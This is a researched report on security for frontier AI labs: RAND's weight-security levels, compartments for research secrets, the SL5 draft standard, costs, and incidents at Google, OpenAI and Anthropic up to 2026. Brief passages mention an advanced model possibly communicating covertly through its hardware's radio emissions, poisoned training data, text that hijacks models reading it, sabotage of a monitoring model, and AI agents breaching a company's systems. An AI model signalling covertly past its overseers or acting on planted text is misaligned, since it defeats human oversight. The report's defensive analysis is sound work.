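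SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. At SL3 the company has to assume that attackers already have some unexpected access, perhaps because they work there or know of a software flaw that nobody has reported. It therefore needs independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the others fail completely. As a rule of thumb, SL3 calls for two such layers, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight.

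Stopping researchers from copying the weights is difficult because they need to experiment with them. One option at SL3 is to let them run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limit how much data can leave it. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, at which copying one terabyte would take about 285 years. Stealing a useful model would take less time, because a compressed model can still perform well and a thief might need only part of it. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the whole, which would cut the time to less than 30 years.

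In another, less reassuring RAND example, each approved researcher is allowed a gigabyte of output a month, and there are perhaps 50 such accounts. A thief with one account would need about eight years to take the 100 useful gigabytes, but an attacker who controlled all 50 could take them in two months. A developer that limits each person's output therefore needs to limit the total as well.

SL4 applies a total limit to every connection and enforces it in hardware, for example with cables that can carry only a little data. RAND tentatively suggests a ceiling of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. It also assumes that the useful part could be a tenth of the full size, which could still leak in two years. Some experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

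They agreed much more about confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. RAND included it at SL4 even though, in mid-2024, the technology was not ready for routine use and the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

Experts disagreed most about what it takes to stop an attack by a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would mean companies could provide the security mostly by themselves. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation, in which case even a government project would fail. RAND took a position between them, judging that SL5 was not possible in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

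RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Nobody certifies that a laboratory has reached SL3, and a company could get the same protection with different measures. It could also adopt nearly every measure on the list and remain easy to steal from, because strong software defences don't help against a bribed employee. The credibility of a claim to have reached a level therefore depends on how well the company's security has been tested. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants elite outside teams to attack the company using access to its code and employees' logins.

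### What changes for insiders

At SL1, the company gives new employees basic security training and records who opens the weights. SL2 adds regular training for everyone and simulated attacks to see who falls for them. But the whole relevant development team may still have access to the weights, and SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

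SL3 is the first level at which the company guards against theft by its own staff. It checks every employee's background, and every six months it screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work with them directly in an isolated room, and at most 20 copy them. Some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

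SL3 also relies on colleagues to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking material out of their organisations, which found that people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases.

States are much better than criminals at only some kinds of recruitment. The experts gave a criminal group a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success with bribery or extortion, the same as a standard state operation. But they gave the criminals at most a 20 per cent chance of planting a job candidate, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for a standard state operation and more than 80 per cent for a top-priority one.

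SL4 therefore goes well beyond normal employment checks. Staff with access to internal systems come under a programme like the one the American government requires for classified information, and those with direct access to the weights under something like its reliability programme for people who handle nuclear weapons, with some monitoring and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. The company also vets its investors, because they could pressure it. Any change to the software that controls access to the weights waits at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't approve a malicious change overnight.

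At SL5 nobody may work with the system alone.

A company could impose most of these rules by itself, but it can't check applicants against an intelligence agency's files without the agency's cooperation. Those files are where a planted candidate is most likely to show up.

### Why research secrets are harder to contain

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights. They drew mainly on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco with 20 specialists, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The specialists judged which attackers could use each method and how well the defences worked. The researchers then compared the two sets of answers to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

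They listed 44 methods of attack, including six specific to insights. Most of the six exploit the fact that a person can see, hear or remember an idea. For example, an attacker might watch a screen or draw a researcher into conversation.

Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. A company can rule out many attacks by keeping weights off every laptop, but its researchers carry training methods in their heads. Limits on outgoing data, which could delay the theft of a terabyte for years, don't protect an idea that fits into a few sentences. Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to protect their research secrets before their weights.

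Some ideas also become visible once a company sells a product that uses them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, a concept that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Better security could protect the details of how a company trained such a model, but not the knowledge that the approach works. Other insights are not visible in the product and may stay secret for years.

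The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. Each insight security level (ISL) aims to stop the same attackers as the weight level with the same number and builds on that level's measures.

| Level | How the company divides its knowledge | Other typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal compartments | Private AI systems for internal tests, software that detects intruders |
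| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Encrypted communication, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Named compartments, each with a list of authorised people | Labels on sensitive documents, no personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates compartments, even from privileged users | Soundproof and radio-shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships |
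| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Government clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work, living quarters on site |

A laboratory can choose different levels on the two scales. It might want SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. But it can't neglect the weights, because a stolen model can reveal some of the methods behind it.

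Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how the levels would affect working life but do not estimate their cost in dollars. ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden, and many laboratories may already meet them. ISL3 starts to restrict how people work, though defence contractors and other regulated companies already accept similar rules. ISL4 and ISL5 would change the whole organisation. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which strict compartments prevent. The company's own AI tools also cause problems, since a coding assistant that can read everything might reveal one team's secrets to another.

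The specialists disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth it. Most of those from intelligence considered shielded rooms and similar protections essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted their value. They disagreed more about whether the secrets justified the disruption than about how much the measures would cost or how well they would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list only one participant as an expert in AI research, so the group was better qualified to judge the threat than how much the measures would harm research.

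Isolated buildings, cleared staff and separate suppliers for different compartments can take years to arrange, so a laboratory needs to start before it has a secret that a state would mount a top-priority operation to steal.

### What the laboratories have promised

RAND designed its security levels for weights partly because AI companies' safety policies called for security in proportion to a model's dangers but included no concrete plans for it. The companies have since added detail, though not all of them have adopted RAND's scale.

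Google DeepMind uses the scale directly in its Frontier Safety Framework. The February 2025 version recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It addressed these recommendations to the whole industry, because one company's precautions achieve little if others leave similar models exposed. SL4 is not designed to stop a state's top-priority operations, so the recommendation falls short of what Aschenbrenner wanted for an automated researcher.

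OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security for models with dangerous capabilities and lists relevant kinds of controls, but does not tie them to a RAND level. In its vaguer framework of February 2025, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical, but did not specify which attackers it meant to stop.

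Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not correspond exactly to RAND's. It first applied ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The security plans it published in October 2024, which it called non-binding, look much like RAND's SL3. They include temporary access to weights, subject to other people's approval, research tools that don't expose the weights directly, and fake weights to lure intruders (Anthropic, policy history page, 2026).

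A laboratory could satisfy Anthropic's ASL-3 without reaching RAND's SL3, because ASL-3 leaves out some of the people SL3 is meant to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widened ASL-3's exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they work for a state. SL3 covers a senior researcher who decides to steal the weights, and such a person may well count as a sophisticated insider.

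Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The original had committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic now argues that pausing while others continued would let less careful developers take the lead. Aschenbrenner described the same collective-action problem, but Anthropic applies it to safety measures in general.

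The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this division, with separate sections for industry-wide recommendations, the company's own safety roadmap and its risk reports.

In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that one company might be unable to meet the requirements of its higher levels, and cited RAND's conclusion about SL5. That conclusion is a good reason not to promise SL5 without government help, but a weaker reason to avoid firm commitments at lower levels, since RAND thought companies could reach SL3 with measures they already knew how to build.

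## The SL5 standard for withstanding a top state effort

RAND's 2024 list of SL5 measures gives laboratories a goal but is not detailed enough to build a data centre from. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published the first draft of a more detailed standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a laboratory would have to build, buy and organise to withstand a leading state's top-priority operation.

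The task force began work in March 2025. Its small staff leads about 100 technical specialists from frontier laboratories, government and data centre companies, and a second group of senior security figures advises them. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, but note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the draft.

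The aim is to give laboratories the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A laboratory would prepare in advance so that it could switch to full SL5 security within six months of deciding to, and its staff could work under looser rules until then. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. They think a model's value at that stage would come increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from selling access to it. This matters for the design because nobody outside the company could use a model on the network they describe.

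### Why the draft begins with buildings, chips and staff

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each measure, or "control", is a general instruction with blanks for the organisation to fill in. One control, for example, requires two people to approve any action the organisation considers sensitive. An overlay keeps the original wording, fills in some blanks and adds guidance. For this control, Thiergart and colleagues add that at least one of the two people must hold the highest level of internal clearance if the action involves model weights. Many companies already follow the NIST catalogue, so they need to learn only what is different.

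The draft covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families. The two largest groups are protecting systems and communications, with 11 controls, and suppliers, with 9. A complete standard would be far longer. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build it on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

The first version of the SL5 standard concentrates on requirements that take years to meet, even though some of the details are still undecided. It leaves out most of what a company could do quickly, because a company can replace its passwords in a week but can't easily add radio shielding to a finished building or new security circuits to a finished chip.

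### Five requirements that take years

**Shielded buildings.** People may use the protected network only from a "Red Zone", a space built to the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive material. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and every entrance has two sets of interlocking doors. It has no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. These rules protect against intruders and eavesdroppers, including those who pick up the faint radio signals that all electronics emit. The racks that hold the weights need a second shield that blocks all but one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Thiergart and colleagues also want this shield because an advanced model might learn to communicate by varying its own equipment's emissions. Builders need to include the shielding from the start, and it affects the choice of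 site and the layout.

**Isolated enclaves for the weights.** The protected network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, "Weight Enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and the machines that train and run them. These machines run only software that the company has tested and digitally signed, and nobody may program interactively on them. This protects the weights from an attacker who has already broken into the rest of the network.

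Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Large transfers between them travel on encrypted drives. This may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead swap updates once a day by carrying drives between them. If this doesn't work, a company needs all the electricity for a training run in one place, which makes the power problem harder. The company therefore has to settle its security design before it chooses where to build.

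A server's main processor usually manages the work of its AI chips and can read their memory, so a hacker who controls the server may be able to copy the model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues require chips that can block the server's access to their memory, encrypt everything they send to other chips, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering.

Current products don't meet all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's processor for some of their protection, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to stop physical attacks. A laboratory has to persuade chipmakers to add the missing features before they send a design to the factory. Even then, an attacker might get data out by combining several permitted operations, which current chips have no mechanism to prevent.

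The company vets staff according to the sensitivity of their jobs, which it sorts into five levels. All employees fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the government uses for security clearances, and the company also interviews candidates for the top two levels and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. These measures mainly guard against employees whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or planted. A vetting department takes years to build, and the company must also work out how much staff monitoring the law allows in states such as California and Illinois.

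**Quarantine for incoming data.** All outside data stays in a physically separate area until an automated system has screened it, and people review at least some of what the system flags. Without this screening, an attacker could plant training examples that give the model a hidden weakness, or text that hijacks any model that reads it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing screening method is good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker. They require companies to invest in research on better methods, but that research may not produce them by 2029.

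### How long the weights would take to leave

Thiergart and colleagues also require a hardware-enforced limit on how much data can leave a Weight Enclave. They let each company set the limit, since it depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects.

The table assumes the weights take up 2 terabytes and compares an ordinary fast connection with two possible limits. The last column uses RAND's assumption that a thief may need only a tenth of the file.

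| Outgoing rate | Whole file (2 terabytes) | Useful tenth (200 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes a second (no limit) | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 23 days |
| 1 kilobyte a second | 63 years | About 6 years |

A low enough limit works even if nobody notices the theft. State hackers often go undetected for years, so a limit that lets the useful part out in 23 days would give little protection.

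A very low limit makes the model hard to use. One kilobyte holds about 170 words of English, so if each copy of the model writes 50 words a second, a limit of one kilobyte a second is enough for only three copies. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second is enough for more than 300. Compressing the text would help somewhat, but a laboratory with thousands of automated researchers would want a high limit just when the model was most worth stealing.

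Thiergart and colleagues suggest some ways around this. The company could do more of the work inside the enclave, remove the model's written reasoning before its answers leave, or send out only an experiment plan for a weaker model to carry out. All of this assumes the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. If they aren't, the limit won't work and the company will need a different defence.

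Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article on security at AI companies. It enforces the limit in its network but not yet in hardware. RAND expects hardware enforcement from SL4 upwards. An intruder who took control of the network might be able to raise a limit set there, but couldn't send more data through a physical connection than the connection can carry.

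Some thefts don't involve sending a large file. An insider could walk out with one of the drives the company uses for transfers, though encryption should make it useless without the key. Research secrets are small enough to get through any practical limit on outgoing data, and a rival could still distil the model from the answers that leave the enclave.

The limit also doesn't prevent sabotage, because the attacker is putting data in, and a laboratory can't restrict incoming data nearly as tightly when training requires so much of it. An attacker who couldn't steal a model could try to corrupt it, or corrupt a second model that the laboratory uses to watch the first for dangerous behaviour. Thiergart argued in the talk *Security* (May 2025) that sabotage would become more tempting if Chinese laboratories drew level with American ones, because they would then have less to gain from theft.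 Damage that made a model worse only gradually could go unnoticed for a long time.

### What it would cost

The draft standard does not estimate the cost of meeting it, and the public figures are rough. In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the executive director of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. The speaker had worked on Anthropic's security team but did not claim much confidence in this number.

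Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He doesn't separate the extra cost of security from the cost of the data centre itself, most of which is for chips that a company would buy anyway. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's Abilene site would cost $32 billion without SL5 security. In *After Mythos*, the think tank IAPS proposes a small secure facility for running finished models, partly to find out what advanced security would cost.

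The effect on research may matter more to a laboratory than the expense. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running many experiments or using a new tool. A false alarm might lock them out of their work until someone investigated it. They could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and would see fewer results from other teams. They might also lose unrestricted use of the company's best model as an assistant, a loss that matters more as the models get better at research. Some would enjoy the job less and leave.

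SL5 could hinder safety research more than other research. Much safety research tests how the newest model misbehaves and whether attempts to correct it work, which requires wide access to that model. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights themselves, so they would have to work in the enclave, where they could not program interactively and could take out only a limited amount of data. A company that adopted SL5 to prevent the theft of dangerous AI might therefore take longer to learn how to control it.

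A laboratory can reduce the risk of malicious code by writing its own versions of public tools, but these will probably contain more undiscovered mistakes than the originals, at least until AI systems become good enough to find them. Programmers around the world have used the public versions for years and found many of their flaws, whereas a new internal tool would have only a few hundred users.

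Nobody has measured the total slowdown. Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent was only an illustration, and the real figure will depend largely on how many people have to work under the strictest rules. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), an article that doubts whether a secret national AI project is feasible, Nevo said that most laboratory work doesn't require direct access to the weights and that SL5 would affect only small groups.

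The 2026 draft makes this harder to believe. It is meant to protect research secrets as well as weights, and it puts every access point to the protected network, including any in a San Francisco office, in a Red Zone. Anyone without the highest internal clearance needs a constant escort there. Read literally, the draft would require a company to clear hundreds of researchers to a level designed for the few people who look after the weights, or to employ many escorts. Thiergart and colleagues may loosen this in a later version, since they say the building rules should depend on whether a company wants to protect only its weights or its methods too.

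### Whether laboratories can be ready in time

Outsiders have made several guesses about the laboratories' security. In early 2024, the director of Palisade Research put most of them between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. None of these guesses is based on an audit. If they are about right, the laboratories advanced by less than one level in two years, and each level is harder to reach than the one before.

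Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Security Priorities* that a laboratory could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active government support. Counting from 2026, that puts SL5 in 2031 at the earliest, two years after the task force's later target date. Their agenda draws on the views of more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research, but they don't explain how they arrived at five years. Some of them work for Irregular, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations.

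The two dates are a little closer than they look. The task force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, not necessarily to have it running by then. But the switch is supposed to take only six months, so nearly all the slow work would have to be finished beforehand. On its Institute for Security and Technology page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group concedes that automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 on the default path.

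Nevo proposes a national sprint to shorten the wait. The White House would coordinate two or three years of work on software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as threat intelligence. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software automatically and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. Other agencies would help chipmakers adopt anti-tampering technology that the government has not yet shared, and trace where the parts of an AI system come from.

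The government would work towards SL5 data centres in three steps. It would first study whether such a centre is feasible and whether it could convert an existing site. It would then build small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. These could test the technology, handle sensitive government work and hold models found to be dangerous only after training. If the pilots succeeded, the Defense or Energy Department would lead construction of full-scale centres. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

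Like the task force, Nevo wants companies to have the option of SL5 but doesn't say they must use it immediately. This is a sensible answer to the worry about slowing research, because most of the preparation would not disturb a laboratory's daily work. It is also easier to justify when nobody knows how soon a model will need the protection. But if a company has never worked under strict rules, its staff may be unable to adapt in six months, however good its buildings are. A laboratory could test this in advance by having one team work under the full rules.

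Thiergart sounded less confident in her talk than the 2028/2029 target suggests. She called SL5 "really, really hard" and estimated that the work was about three years late, but thought it was still possible. She proposed making the systems radically simpler, because every extra component gives an attacker another way in. She also believed that the United States couldn't just copy its existing rules for secret work, because government clearances take too long, strict separation between teams would reduce productivity too much, and laboratories depend on foreign technical staff whom they can't replace.

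*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites many of the same problems as reasons for doubt. A full background check can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come originally from China. Investigators might be unable to complete checks on many of the people a secret project would want to hire. Strict rules could also drive researchers away. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

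Nevo himself raised the most serious technical doubt when he told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Decades of experience show that an encryption device can use a secret key millions of times without revealing it, but engineers have no comparable experience with AI models. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping protected models off the internet. A company that wanted to sell access to its best model would have to forgo SL5 for that model or sell a weaker one. The lost revenue could be the highest cost of SL5 for a company that depends on its customers to pay for the next training run.

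### What money can buy and what only a state can supply

A company with enough money can build shielded rooms, order better chips, isolate its network and hire investigators, but there are other things it can't get without a government's cooperation.

| Need | What a company can buy | What a government adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Interviews, references and lawful background checks | Intelligence files, legal penalties for lying and power to ask more intrusive questions |
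| Threat intelligence | Commercial reports on known hacking groups | Classified warnings about planned operations |
| Testing | Professional hackers who work within the law | Attacks with a state's own tools, spies and secret software flaws |
| Physical protection | Fences, alarms and private guards | Military forces and counterintelligence officers |
| Equipment | Commercial encryption devices from two different suppliers | Devices certified by the NSA for classified information |
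| Certification | Approval by its own security chief | Inspection by an independent authority |

Vetting is the clearest case. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five vetting levels as the closest a private company can get to government clearances, and they leave open whether that is enough. A government doesn't necessarily have to give every researcher a full clearance, which Thiergart and colleagues object to because of the delay. Gekker and colleagues suggest it could run only the most useful parts of the investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services. Nevo points to the nuclear industry as a precedent for special screening rules at private companies.

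Government testing is nearly as hard to replace. A company can't know that it has reached SL5 unless somebody attacks it as a leading state would, and private testers can't legally plant a spy on the staff or break into a supplier that never agreed to the test. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to carry out such attacks every three months, including some that start with an employee's login. The agencies would have to trust the laboratories with some knowledge of their methods, and would need access to the laboratories' most sensitive systems.

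Whether a company can provide its own armed protection depends more on the scale of the attack. Private guards can stop a burglar or a small armed group, but no company can be expected to fight off a foreign military. Gekker and colleagues also want the government to deter attacks by deciding in advance how it would respond to the theft of model weights, for example with sanctions. Companies can't threaten a foreign state with sanctions or negotiate with it.

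A government can supply most of this without taking over a laboratory. It can share intelligence voluntarily and provide certified encryption devices to a company that becomes a government contractor. Deeper vetting would probably need a new law. The NSA already helps companies detect threats through voluntary partnerships, and IAPS proposes extending these to AI developers and their data centres. Nevo's plan goes furthest because it includes state-owned data centres, but the state would not own the companies that use them.

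Nevo argues that companies bear only part of the harm when a foreign state compromises their models. If a state planted a hidden weakness to use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits would not fall, so it would have little commercial reason to spend billions on finding it. Competition further discourages this spending, as Aschenbrenner also argued. As an alternative to subsidies and compulsory standards, Thiergart suggested offering laboratories cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations if they reach a given security level.

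Palisade's director thought SL5 would need heavy government involvement but opposed giving the government the whole job. The director cited the government's own record of breaches, its limits on pay, and the fact that many of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies. The government's advantage is in attack, which makes it more useful for testing a laboratory's defences than for building them.

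## Thefts, intrusions and copying at AI companies, 2022 to 2026

RAND's attack scores and the SL5 draft rest largely on specialists' opinions of what a determined attacker could do. The public record of what people have taken from AI companies is short, and most of it comes from prosecutors, journalists and the companies themselves, but it provides some check on Aschenbrenner's claim that the laboratories are easy to penetrate.

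### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that the material covered the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. Prosecutors also accused Ding of taking chip designs meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, but Reuters does not mention model weights.

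While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The authorities arrested him in March 2024, almost two years after the first uploads. These details come from China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

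The main question in court became whether Ding was working for the Chinese state. Prosecutors noted that he had cited China's national AI policies in presentations to investors. He had also written, in an application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as being for China's benefit.

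In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. He upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

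The case therefore isn't proof of state espionage, although people often cite it as an example. But if an employee as disorganised as the judge described could spend eleven months copying files from one of the world's most experienced technology companies, a trained agent could presumably have taken more. This is evidence about Google's defences in 2022 and 2023, which the company may have improved since.

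In October 2026 the American government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese investment company MiraclePlus, and on three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. A law signed in 2023 requires such sanctions against foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets. Sanctions and prosecutions may discourage future thefts, but they can't take back knowledge already gained from stolen files. Only a government can impose these penalties, and it can do so without any control over a laboratory.

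### Three intrusions at OpenAI

In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its AI designs from employees' discussions, but did not reach the company's code or the systems where it builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff that April. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed this in July 2024, as CryptoSlate reported at the time.

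OpenAI's executives may have been right about the intruder, but outsiders have only their word for it. Intelligence agencies could have compared the intrusion with others they had seen and with what they know about foreign services, but OpenAI did not ask for their help. The incident also supports the view that counts of known intrusions understate the true number, since the public learned of this one only because people talked to a newspaper more than a year later.

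In 2026, attackers came closer to OpenAI's technical work in a campaign that spread through widely used free software. They compromised two employees' devices, got into a limited set of internal code repositories and stole a small number of credentials, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*. OpenAI said it found no evidence that they had reached customer data, production systems or core intellectual property. The campaign was so broad that the attackers may not have been looking for AI secrets, but a state could use the same method to target a particular laboratory.

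In July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron entered the accounts of OpenAI employees as research rather than a hostile operation. What an attacker can gain from an employee's account depends on the barriers that remain after login, so at RAND's stricter security levels testers start with a real login and see how far they get.

### Cathedral at Anthropic

Another security start-up, Cathedral, used AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) to get into Anthropic's business systems. The agents took less than 12 hours and got in through software that Anthropic gets from other companies, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral's founders had worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's former cost-cutting office. The company told Anthropic what it had found, and the *Washington Post* reported the story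 in October 2026.

The agents accessed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to IT, sales and human resources information, and that its source code, model weights and users' conversations with Claude remained safe. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws. This reply appears in Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), a Spanish-language summary of the *Post*'s story.

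Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the intrusion's implications for national security and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed normal research standards. Neither company is a neutral judge, because a security start-up gains publicity from a dramatic finding and an AI laboratory has reason to play it down. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, told the *Post* that connecting outside applications to company systems is a huge problem for everyone.

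Laboratories don't store their weights in business systems. Strong protection is expensive, so to some extent a company should protect its sales software less well than its models. But the information Cathedral reached would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, which could use salaries and job offers to choose whom to approach, and meeting transcripts to learn who works on what.

RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that a bigger operation needs more people and more time. If agents can do in half a day what used to take a skilled team much longer, a criminal group may be able to attempt operations that only a state could attempt before. Anthropic's defenders can use agents too, and Cathedral's test doesn't show which side gains more.

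### A recorder in a conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. People regularly use the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the Justice Department's account in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026).

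The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October for allegedly planting a recording device in the company's offices (CBS News, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, 2026). The complaint alleges that the engineer, who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, had no authority to attend meetings in the conference room where the device was found, and later returned and appeared to look for it. Officials described an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*, 2026). In November the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

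The engineer's nationality is not evidence that a government was involved, and prosecutors brought no charge that would imply it. The engineer faces up to five years in prison, while each economic espionage count in Ding's case carried up to 15.

OpenAI's staff found the recorder within days, whoever planted it, and that was much faster than anyone stopped Ding. But a recording of a single meeting may be enough to reveal an important idea.

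### Copying a model by asking it questions

The largest group of public accusations concerns distillation, which requires no break-in. A developer sends a strong model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model on the answers. Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because the new model can learn how to work through problems, as well as the conclusions.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and in June it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more fraudulent accounts. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech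 Giants at Odds* (2026) describes these complaints.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said it had traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers at the lab. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released its model Kimi K3, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026).

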